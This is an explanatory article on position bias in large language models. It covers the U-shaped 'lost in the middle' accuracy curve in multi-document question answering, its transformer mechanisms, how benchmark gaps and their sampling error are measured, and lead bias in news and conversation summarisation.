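# Position bias in long inputs: lead bias and the U-shaped curve in large language models

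## What position bias is and how it is measured

Position bias is a change in a large language model's output caused by where a piece of information appears in the input, even though the information itself stays the same. (Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Suppose someone asks a model who got the first Nobel Prize in physics and gives it twenty short passages from Wikipedia. One passage names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The other nineteen cover related topics, such as Norwegian Americans or the physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer, and do not contain the answer. The model answers correctly when the Röntgen passage comes first, but it may get the answer wrong when that passage is moved to tenth place and nothing else changes.

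Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested language models on 2,655 real Google queries in *Lost in the Middle* and found that accuracy was often highest when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input. Researchers call the passage with the answer the gold document and any text without it a distractor.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) consider inputs made up of a question and K segments of text. They define a model as free of position bias if its score, averaged over a whole dataset, stays about the same however the segments are ordered. Because the score is an average, a model can meet this definition even if the order changes which questions it gets right. For example, it could get 70 questions in 100 right under each of two orders, but a different 70 each time. The definition also assumes that order carries no meaning. That is true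 of a pile of search results, but hardly of the sections of a scientific article, where shuffling damages the text itself.

Models take in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. An input with twenty passages, as in the Nobel example, runs to more than 2,048 tokens, which is too long for many earlier models because developers often trained them with windows of only 512 to 2,048 tokens. The models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 had windows of about 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, and some windows now hold millions. Even when a text fits in the window, the model may not use all of it equally well.

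### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The model then predicts the next token from the final vector of the last token in the input, so the Röntgen passage can affect the prediction only through that vector.

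Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Each token's vector yields three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the network takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can see, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by a constant and turns them into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The update is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

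Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to one, so a larger weight for one token leaves less for the others. If a fourth token with a score of 2 joins these three, the weight of the first falls from 0.67 to 0.40 even though its score has not changed. Softmax never reduces a weight to exactly zero, so it cannot cut the link between two tokens completely, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, and each head computes its own weights.

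The causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones. Before the softmax, the network sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. Token 5, for example, can draw only on tokens 1 to 5. Every later token can draw on the first one, both directly and through the tokens in between, but no other token in the input can draw on the last one. If the question comes after the documents, the network has to build its vectors for the documents without access to the question. Some older designs include an encoder, which processes the input without this mask, but most current language models consist only of masked layers.

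A residual connection adds a layer's input to what the layer computes, so the output is x + f(x) instead of f(x) alone (the 2017 design also rescales the sum). A token's own vector can therefore pass through the whole stack without going through attention. This matters a good deal for the last token, because the model predicts from that token's position. The last token's information can reach the output there directly, whereas information from any other token must pass through at least one attention step, where it competes for weight.

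Without a mask, attention does not depend on the order of the tokens, because a weighted sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. Positional encoding supplies that order. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes as a core component of modern transformers. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j only through the distance i − j.

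Suppose a query and a key are two-dimensional vectors of length one that point the same way before rotation, and each turns by one degree per position. Their score is 0.98 at a distance of 10 tokens and 0.50 at a distance of 60, wherever the pair is in the input. A real model splits each vector into many pairs of numbers and turns each pair at its own speed. Another scheme, ALiBi, subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance. Wu and colleagues argue that under either scheme, a single layer's attention tends to weaken with distance.

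### The curves

Position bias can be measured by plotting a model's accuracy against the position of the gold document in the input. A model without position bias is equally accurate at every position. Primacy means that accuracy is higher near the start than in the middle, and recency means that it is higher near the end than in the middle. When a model shows both, the plot is a U-shaped curve, also known as "lost in the middle". Distance-based bias means that accuracy rises from the start of the input to the end. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) turns these definitions into indices by subtracting the accuracy in the middle from the accuracy at each end.

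Lead bias is a term from summarisation, where the curve's vertical axis is instead the share of the summary that comes from each part of the source. If a summariser has lead bias, the curve starts high and then falls, and the opening gets a larger share than its importance warrants.

People recalling a list also remember its first and last items best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues note the likeness, but it is only an analogy. Psychologists usually explain the human effect by rehearsal and short-term memory, whereas a model's attention can in principle reach any token in the window.

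### The gap between the best and the worst position

The simplest measure of position bias is the accuracy at the best position minus the accuracy at the worst. Li and colleagues write it as Δ = max e − min e, where e is the accuracy with the gold document at a given position. They use twenty documents and place the gold one 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three invented models in the same layout.

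| Place of the gold document | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 70 | 66 | 69 | 77 | 12 |
| Model B | 66 | 69 | 72 | 75 | 78 | 12 |
| Model C | 41 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 41 | 2 |

Models A and B have the same gap, but A's curve is U-shaped and B's slopes with distance, so identifying the kind of bias requires looking at the curve as well as the gap. Model C has almost no position bias but is by far the least accurate of the three. For this reason, Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy with no documents and with only the gold document, which gives a floor and a ceiling for interpreting the curve.

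Chance alone also makes the gap larger than zero. Li and colleagues asked 500 questions per language at each position. At 70 per cent accuracy, a score from 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, and the best and worst of five independent scores would differ by nearly five points on average even if position made no difference. The same 500 questions recur at every position, so much of this noise cancels and the gap expected from chance is smaller. Still, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of bias. Testing more positions can widen the gap but never narrow it, so it is risky to compare a study of three positions with a study of five.

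### Using a passage well and using it often

In question answering, the only thing to measure at each position is whether the model found the answer there. Summaries involve two quantities, which studies often conflate. One is accuracy, or faithfulness, which is how well the source supports what the summary says about each part. The other is coverage, which is how much of the summary comes from each part of the source. A summary may take nearly everything from the opening and report it accurately, or draw evenly on all parts and misreport the middle.

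*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how faithfulness gets mixed up with coverage. Five documents have no content in common, and a five-sentence summary takes one sentence from each, without error. If the whole summary is scored against each document separately, it looks only 20 per cent faithful to any of them, because four of the five sentences have nothing to do with that document. The low score reflects coverage. Wan and colleagues instead score each sentence against every document and keep the highest score, which amounts to assigning the sentence to the document it came from. The summary then scores as fully faithful. This method is less reliable for a sentence that the model made up, because such a sentence has no true source and is assigned to whichever document resembles it most.

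Uneven coverage, unlike uneven accuracy, can be correct. Journalists usually put the most important facts first, a structure they call the inverted pyramid, so a program that copies the first three sentences of a news article makes a strong baseline. According to *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019), it beat many neural systems on two standard news collections, as measured by ROUGE, a score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) found that the neural systems of the time relied too heavily on the opening, which hurt their summaries of articles with important content further down.

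Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, judge a model's coverage against that of human writers. They match each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article, divide the article into ten segments and count how many summary sentences come from each. They do this for both model and human summaries, then compute the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one into the other. If the distributions match, the distance is zero and the model has no position bias on this measure, even if both take half their sentences from the first tenth of the article. In their example of a biased summary, the article describes a man who loses his phone on a kayaking trip and finds it hours later in the mud of the riverbank. The human summary includes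 the recovery, but the model's summary ends with the loss. Because the test treats human summaries as the standard of importance, any position bias their writers had also affects the measure.

### What "longer" means

Many disagreements about position bias concern what happens as inputs grow, and "longer" can mean more tokens, a larger share of the context window, or more documents. Liu and colleagues increased all three at once by going from 10 documents to 20 and then 30. A model with a window of about 4,000 tokens could fit 10 or 20 documents but not 30. In a window of 100,000 tokens, 30 documents took up only a small part.

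Veseli and colleagues measure relative input length, which is the length of the input divided by the size of the model's context window. An input of 32,000 tokens has a relative length of 1 for a model with a 32,000-token window and 0.25 for a model with a 128,000-token window. Within any one model, relative length rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so separating their effects requires comparing models with different windows, which usually differ in size and training as well.

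The effect of the number of documents can be tested separately from the effect of the number of tokens. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) started with questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which held the information needed for the answer. They gradually removed distractors until only the supporting paragraphs remained, each time lengthening the remaining paragraphs with text from the same Wikipedia pages to restore the original token count. The supporting information stayed in roughly the same place. Most of the models did better with fewer documents, by 5 to 10 per cent on average, though the Qwen2 models scored about the same throughout. So when accuracy falls after documents are added, the extra tokens need not be the whole cause. Token count does seem to matter too, since *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite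 Perfect Retrieval* (2025) identifies input length as a source of error separate from failed retrieval and distraction.

Input length also changes what a relative position such as "the middle" means. The middle is 1,000 tokens from the end of a 2,000-token input but 64,000 tokens from the end of a 128,000-token input. Because RoPE and ALiBi depend on distance in tokens, two curves with the same horizontal-axis labels (first, middle, last) may compare positions that are very different for the network.

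## Finding one document among twenty, in 2023 and in 2026

The test that made the U-shaped curve widely known used inputs of only a few thousand tokens. Liu and colleagues gave each model a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each, and told it to answer from those passages alone. One passage, the gold document, contained the answer. The others, the distractors, were the passages that a search system, Contriever, ranked as most relevant to the question, excluding any that contained an accepted answer. They arranged the distractors in order of decreasing relevance and, in the 20-passage test, placed the gold document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. They counted an output as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

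The main runs covered two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B, and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-1.3. (30B means 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) Measured with GPT-3.5-Turbo's tokenizer, ten passages averaged 1,476 tokens, twenty averaged 2,946 and thirty averaged 4,419. The table gives accuracy in per cent with twenty passages, with no documents (the floor) and with the gold document alone (the ceiling).

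| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 | 4.2 |

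GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the steep curve that people usually have in mind. With the gold document in 10th or 15th place, it scored lower than with no documents at all. The instruction to use only the passages probably contributed, since it discouraged the model from answering from memory. LongChat's accuracy mostly falls as the gold document moves later, with a small recovery at the end. MPT and Claude have shallow U-shaped curves, with drops of four or five points. Over 2,655 questions, these drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are much smaller than the drop of more than 20 points that later papers tend to quote.

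Adding passages reduced accuracy far more in the middle than at the ends. For the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window, accuracy at the worst position fell from 61.0 per cent with ten passages to 54.1 with twenty and 50.5 with thirty. At the first position it fell only from 76.9 to 73.4, and at the last it rose from 62.5 to 63.7.

The size of the window made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues tested two versions each of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, one with a much larger window than the other. On inputs that fitted both versions of a model, their scores differed by at most 0.3 points. Twenty passages fill about 72 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's smaller window and 18 per cent of its larger one. At this scale, the amount of text affected the scores, but the share of the window it filled had no visible effect.

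The U-shaped curve persisted when the researchers shuffled the distractors and said in the prompt that the order was random. This check guards against the possibility that models have learned to trust the top of a ranked list. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 questions, also showed the curve and had the highest absolute performance of any model.

In their runs with Llama-2, an open model family from Meta, the curve changed shape with model size. The 7-billion-parameter version did best with the gold document near the end and gained almost nothing from having it at the start. The 13-billion version had a U-shaped curve with a 20-point gap, which further training on instructions and human feedback cut to about 10. The 70-billion version had a U with or without that training. A small replication, posted on the forum LessWrong as *lost in the middle replicates*, ran a compressed Llama-2 7B on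 the original ten-passage data. Accuracy again dipped when the gold document was fifth, though the author thought the curve looked more like a Nike swoosh than a U.

### Looking up a key among random strings

Question answering mixes several abilities, so Liu and colleagues also built a test of retrieval alone. The model receives 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs, in which every key and value is a random 128-bit identifier, and has to return the value for a given key. Because the identifiers are random, the model can't answer from memory and has no meaning to interpret. The inputs are longer than in the question-answering test, at about 3,800, 7,000 and 14,900 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

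Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, although it had been unremarkable at question answering. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT again did worst in the middle, and with 300 pairs the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 45.6 per cent right at its worst position. With 140 pairs and the wanted key near the start, LongChat tended to write a program for looking up the key instead of giving the value. So low accuracy at one position can come from misinterpreting the task as well as from failing to find the information.

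Every model scored close to perfect when the key came before the list as well as after it. This is plausibly because, under the causal mask, the network can compare each pair with the key while building that pair's vectors only if the key comes first. But repeating the question before the passages barely improved question answering, so the question's position after the passages cannot be the main reason for the U-shaped curve in that task.

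Newer open models do this lookup well. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B, which has less than a quarter of MPT's parameters, scored 97.8 per cent with 75 pairs, 96.8 with 140 and 92.0 with 300.

### The repeat of October 2026

Li and colleagues returned to the question-answering test with eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They used 500 questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish from MLQA, a multilingual collection of questions and the passages that answer them. They kept the 2023 layout of 20 documents, with the gold one in the same five places. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst positions, with thinking mode off.

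| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
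| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as models grow, with a few outliers. Most of the shrinking happens between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Above that size, the average gap varies between 2.2 and 4.1 points with no clear trend, and DeepSeek-V4 has the same average as Qwen3-8B, which is about 200 times smaller. GPT-5.2 is the only model with a gap below three points in all four languages.

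Averaged over the models, the gap is 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. The gap varies more between models than between languages, which agrees with earlier work. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) compared English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese and found that position bias depends mainly on the model, with some variation by language. Still, three large models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, have gaps of 5.5 to 6.3 points in Arabic, against less than three in English.

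Most of the models still have a U-shaped curve, with better scores at the two ends than in the middle. The shape seems to depend on the task. In a separate multiple-choice test, where the correct option moves between the labels A and D, Li and colleagues found that models generally scored much higher when the correct option came first. The gaps in that test can also be far larger. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on the Chinese version, so a model with a flat curve over twenty documents may still show position bias on other kinds of input.

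Thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, flattened the curves of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 over the twenty documents. To find out why, Li and colleagues gave each question one point for every position at which DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, up to five, and examined the 65 questions on which thinking mode scored higher. In 38.4 per cent of these, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile documents that contradicted each other. In 27.7 per cent, it had cited supporting documents but missed the most relevant one. The remaining 33.9 per cent had no visible explanation.

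This analysis measures accuracy more than the effect of position. A question that goes from wrong at all five positions to right at all five counts as a win for thinking mode, even though its position curve is flat in both modes. The 65 questions also exclude those on which thinking mode did worse, which may be common on easy material, since DeepSeek-V4 scored lower with thinking mode on the multiple-choice test. The analysis does suggest a mechanism, which is that a model restating the relevant documents in its reasoning moves their content close to the end of the input, next to where it writes the answer.

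### Sampling error with 500 questions

The gap that chance alone would produce between two positions depends on how often moving the gold document changes whether the model answers correctly. Comparing scores question by question gives the right error bar, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparisons between models. Only questions that the model gets right at just one of the two positions, called flips, affect the difference in the number of correct answers, each by plus or minus one. If a share d of n questions flips and position has no real effect, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(d/n). With one question in ten flipping and n = 500, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

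The gap is the largest of several differences, so it runs higher than a typical one. Among five scores that vary only by chance, the best and the worst lie on average 2.33 standard deviations apart, and in one case out of twenty they lie more than 3.86 apart. The standard deviation that matters here leaves out the noise common to all five positions and equals √(d/2n), which is exactly one point in the example. For 500 questions this gives:

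| Share of questions that flip | Average gap from chance | Gap that chance exceeds 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5.5 |

One measured case suggests that the middle row is about right. Ma and colleagues tested whether a curve is flat by repeatedly shuffling each question's five results among the positions and comparing the real curve's unevenness with that of the shuffled ones. One version of Vicuna-7B, after retraining and an adjustment to its positional encoding, scored 67.7, 63.7, 65.0, 67.7 and 67.7 per cent on 452 questions. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was four points, and the test could not distinguish the curve from a flat one (p = 0.07).

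By that measure, 12 of the 32 gaps in the 2026 table are larger than chance would easily produce: one in English (Qwen3-1.7B), two in Chinese, six in Arabic and three in Spanish. The other seven English gaps average 2.5 points, close to the 2.3 expected if position made no difference. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points is therefore compatible with no bias, and its 0.7-point difference from Qwen3-32B's is not meaningful. The large models' Arabic gaps look real, but accuracy may be less stable in Arabic, and if a fifth of the questions there flipped, the smallest of these gaps would be borderline.

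The shape of the curves is better evidence than the size of the gaps. On a flat curve, the two highest of five scores would fall at the two ends one time in ten. Most of eight models would be unlikely to do better at the ends by luck, even allowing for the fact that they all answered the same questions. Many of these models probably still have a small U-shaped bias, but 500 questions are too few to measure it well in any one model.

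### Random distractors and retrieved ones

The two tests differ in a way that makes the later one easier. Li and colleagues drew their 19 distractors at random from the same dataset, whereas the distractors of 2023 were the top results of a search for the question. If the question is about the first Nobel Prize in physics and the other passages are about river dams and football clubs, the gold document is easy to spot wherever it stands. (Some of the random documents must have been related all the same, since so many of the errors in the analysis above involved conflicting documents.)

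Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, ran the same models with both retrieved and random distractors, which separates the effect of the distractors from that of the model. On Google queries with five passages, moving the gold document from first place to last lowered Llama-2 7B's accuracy by 12.45 per cent among retrieved distractors and 1.16 per cent among random ones. Solar's accuracy fell by 2.72 and 1.34 per cent respectively, while Mixtral's rose by 6.81 and 1.95 per cent. Only TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, kept a strong bias among random passages. Switching to random distractors can therefore remove most of a gap without any change in the model. In the 2026 test, the smallest of the eight models was likewise the one that kept a clear gap in every language.

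The easier task is unlikely to account for the whole improvement, however. In 2023, Liu and colleagues also tested random Wikipedia passages as distractors. Every model scored higher, but accuracy still depended on the gold document's position. The nearly flat English curves of 2026 do look like progress compared with those results.

The curves that Ma and colleagues measured on the 2023 documents show most clearly how newer models perform on the harder passages. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0, 60.0, 59.5, 58.8 and 62.4 per cent at the usual five places, a gap of 8.2 points. Qwen3-8B, which is newer and slightly larger, had a gap of 3.5 points in English among random documents. With 30 passages, Qwen2.5-7B's gap grew to 13.5 points. Larger versions did better, but their curves were still not flat. With 30 passages, scores were higher at the ends than in the middle by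 13.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and by 9.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. On TriviaQA, a different question set, with twenty retrieved passages, scores were 2.6 to 6.3 points higher at the ends than in the middle for all five models tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. A test of GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4 on the 2023 passages is missing, but it would probably show a gap between the one those models show on random documents and that of the Qwen2.5 models. The type of distractor affects overall accuracy as well as the gap. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that a single misleading passage among five lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about six points wherever the gold document was placed.

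Memorised answers also complicate the comparison, because a document's position matters less when a model can answer without it. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1 per cent of the 2023 questions correctly with no documents and 88.3 per cent with only the gold document, so the documents could add about 32 points. A model that answered 80 per cent without documents would have much less room for a gap between positions. Larger models usually memorise more facts from Wikipedia, so part of the effect of size may come from memory instead of better use of the documents. Running the 2026 questions without documents would show how much room each model had.

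Absolute scores from different studies are even harder to compare, because counting an answer as correct when it appears anywhere in the output favors long outputs. Ma and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B scored 8.2 points higher with the 2023 prompt than with one asking for a short phrase, and that the difference vanished when they cut both sets of outputs to 20 words. Score gaps between positions for one model and one prompt are safer to compare, since answer length should vary little with the position of the gold document.

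Neither test has much bearing on what now counts as a long input. Twenty passages come to about 3,000 tokens in English, less than one per cent of a window of several hundred thousand. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, extended both tasks to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end, and that on long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model solved 94 per cent of school arithmetic problems when the problem was at the end of a 64,000-token input and none when it was in the middle. A DeepSeek model solved 98 per cent in either position at 60,000 tokens.

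## Lead bias in summaries of short inputs

In the Nobel example, only one passage contains the answer, so it is clear which text a model should use. There is no single correct choice of text for a summary, and a model that takes most of its material from the opening may be correctly selecting the most important content.

The opening of a news article often works as a summary because reporters tend to put the most important facts first, a structure called the inverted pyramid. The Lead-3 baseline relies on this by copying the first three sentences. Grenander and colleagues give an example where it works and one where it fails. For a report on a cricket match, Lead-3 gives Bangladesh's 79-run win over Pakistan, the two players who scored centuries and the date of the next game, which is almost exactly the human summary. For another article, it gives only a vague remark about standing up for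 one's beliefs and two questions about the consequences of doing so. The human summary of that article is about an Indiana pizzeria that shut down after an online threat. Its owners had said they would not cater a same-sex wedding.

### Position as a shortcut before 2020

Researchers in those years focused on extractive summarisers, which picked whole sentences from the article instead of writing new ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of about 300,000 news articles with human summaries, Lead-3 scored 40.1 on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. BanditSum, one of the strongest neural systems, scored 41.7, and the best possible choice of three sentences scored 56.5. BanditSum therefore achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement over Lead-3.

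Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, studied what such systems had learned. They trained one version of a summariser on normal documents and another on documents with their sentences shuffled, then tested both on normal documents. The scores below are the percentage of two-word sequences in the human summary that also appear in the system's summary.

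| Collection | Opening only | Trained in order | Trained on shuffled text | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| New York Times (news) | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 48.9 |
| DUC 2002 (news) | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 31.8 |
| Reddit (personal stories) | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| AMI (office meetings) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 | 25.0 |

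On all three news collections, the system that saw only shuffled sentences did worse than copying the opening. On Reddit stories and meetings, shuffling did no harm. Order did matter for medical articles, even though the opening alone made a poor summary. The system that saw sentences in order had presumably learned that some later part of the article, such as the conclusions, was worth copying.

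The summariser also made little use of the content of news articles. When Kedzie and colleagues blanked out every noun, its score fell by 0.1 points on CNN/Daily Mail and by 1.7 points on the meetings, from a full score of 5.5. On CNN/Daily Mail, 58 per cent of the sentences it chose were in the opening, although more than a quarter of the sentences worth choosing were in the second half of the article.

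Shuffling also destroys an article's coherence, so the drop on news might have had little to do with position. Grenander and colleagues ruled this out with gentler changes to the text. After normal training, BanditSum scored 33.9 on normal articles but only 20.7 on articles with the sentences in reverse order. After training on reversed articles, it scored 21.4 on normal articles and 33.6 on reversed ones. The system had learned to favor sentences by position, and it learned to favor the end of an article as easily as the start. Adding just one unrelated sentence to the top of each article lowered the normally trained system's score to 31.7. A system trained on shuffled articles scored between 29.7 and 30.9 on every version, so its scores varied less but were three points lower on normal news.

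They then tried to keep the useful part of the position signal while weakening the rest. Training the system on shuffled articles before normal ones had almost no effect. They also tried adding a penalty when the system's sentence scores differed from a target distribution based on each sentence's overlap with the human summary. With this penalty, 65.1 per cent of the chosen sentences came from the opening, down from 69.9 per cent, and ROUGE rose by 0.15 points on average. On the hundred test articles whose important content came latest, ROUGE rose only from 21.6 to 22.0, although 42.2 was possible.

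### Measuring lead bias against human summaries

Chat models can summarise a text on request without training on a particular collection of summaries, and they write their own sentences. In 2024, Chhabra and colleagues tested three of them with the Wasserstein distance described earlier, which compares where in the source text a model's summaries and human ones draw their content. This measure is broader than lead bias because it counts overuse of the ending as much as overuse of the opening.

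Suppose an article has five equal segments. Human summaries take 0.3 of their sentences from the first segment, then 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. A model's summaries take 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The model has 0.2 too much in the first segment. Matching the human distribution means moving 0.1 of that to the third segment, 0.05 to the fourth and 0.05 to the fifth. If position runs from 0 at the start of the article to 1 at the end, neighbouring segments are 0.2 apart, and the Wasserstein distance is

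0.1 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.11

So the model's sentences would have to move by 11 per cent of the article's length on average. For K segments, the general formula is

W = (1/K) Σⱼ |F(j) − G(j)|

where F(j) and G(j) are the shares that the model and the human writers take from the first j segments. Here the differences are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.55, and a fifth of that is again 0.11.

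The distance has no sign, so overuse of the ending can produce the same value as overuse of the opening, and the distributions are needed to tell the two apart. The distance also pools all the articles in a collection, so a model could score close to zero even if it used the opening of articles whose news came late and the ending of those whose news came early.

Chhabra and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-13B and Dolly-v2-7B on four collections, along with two older encoder-decoder models, BART and Pegasus. Human summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and a second news set drew mostly on the opening. Those of Reddit posts and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, drew about equally on all parts. The three chat models stayed close to the human distribution on every collection except XSum, apart from Dolly, which was also far off on Reddit. Llama-2's distance from the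 human distribution on Reddit was 0.044. On XSum, all three drew heavily on the opening, unlike the human summaries. BART was strongly biased on every collection.

Chhabra and colleagues suggest that extreme compression causes the bias on XSum, where articles of up to 286 sentences are summarized in one. But the average XSum article has 19 sentences, fewer than the average Reddit post with 22, and the Reddit summaries are nearly as short, at 1.4 sentences. The bias more likely comes from how XSum was built. Its makers used the BBC's introductory sentence as the summary and removed it from the article, so models receive a news story without its lead. Relying on the opening would make sense if the story were intact. The human distribution may also be flat partly because some of these introductions contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so the matching step assigns them to a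 sentence more or less at random. Matching by shared words has other problems too, though Chhabra and colleagues got similar results with a second matching method.

Training on suitable examples removes most of the bias. BART and Pegasus came close to the human distribution after further training on the collection they were tested on, but moved far from it after training on a different one. Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model that Google trained on many tasks, was only 0.015 from the human distribution on XSum without further training. This fits what Grenander and colleagues found with reversed articles, where the model also drew on whatever part of the text its training had rewarded.

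ROUGE scores would not have revealed this bias. Among the five main models, those with larger distances on XSum tended to have higher ROUGE-1 scores (a rank correlation of 0.90), while on the second news set the ranking was exactly reversed.

### Short conversations

Conversations are a useful contrast to news because they have no inverted pyramid. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,773 conversations, from office meetings to customer-service exchanges, 2,273 in English and 500 in French. Ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each one. Because there are no human summaries to compare with, the method finds the sentences of the conversation that each summary represents worst, labels them as skipped and checks where they occur. A summary has lead bias if the skipped sentences are mostly late in the conversation and recency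 bias if they are mostly early.

In short English conversations, which average 667 tokens, the open models showed lead bias in 41 per cent of cases, recency bias in 28 per cent and neither in the rest. GPT-4o showed lead bias more often, in 61 per cent of cases, and recency bias in 29 per cent.

These figures are hard to interpret without the control summaries that Sun and colleagues built by copying known parts of each conversation. Excluding neutral cases, 78 per cent of the verdicts on extracts from the first 15 per cent of a conversation were lead bias, compared with 54 per cent for extracts drawn at random from the middle. The figure is 59 per cent for the open models, close to the random extracts, and 68 per cent for GPT-4o, about midway between the two controls. So the open models show at most a mild lead bias here, and GPT-4o shows a clearer one.

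The method is also rather noisy. It weights each skipped sentence by the exponential of its word count, so a sentence five words longer than another counts about 150 times as much, and in practice the result depends almost entirely on the longest skipped sentence. The benchmark's measure of the size of the bias, as opposed to its direction, is even less useful, because on short conversations it was higher for random extracts than for extracts from the opening.

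In French, most of the models showed recency bias slightly more often than lead bias. But all the French conversations are calls to the Paris public transport authority, so the difference may come from the kind of conversation rather than the language. Sun and colleagues point out that such calls tend to be resolved near the end, so a summary that favours the ending may be a good one. The same doubt applies to the English results, since people often state their business at the start.

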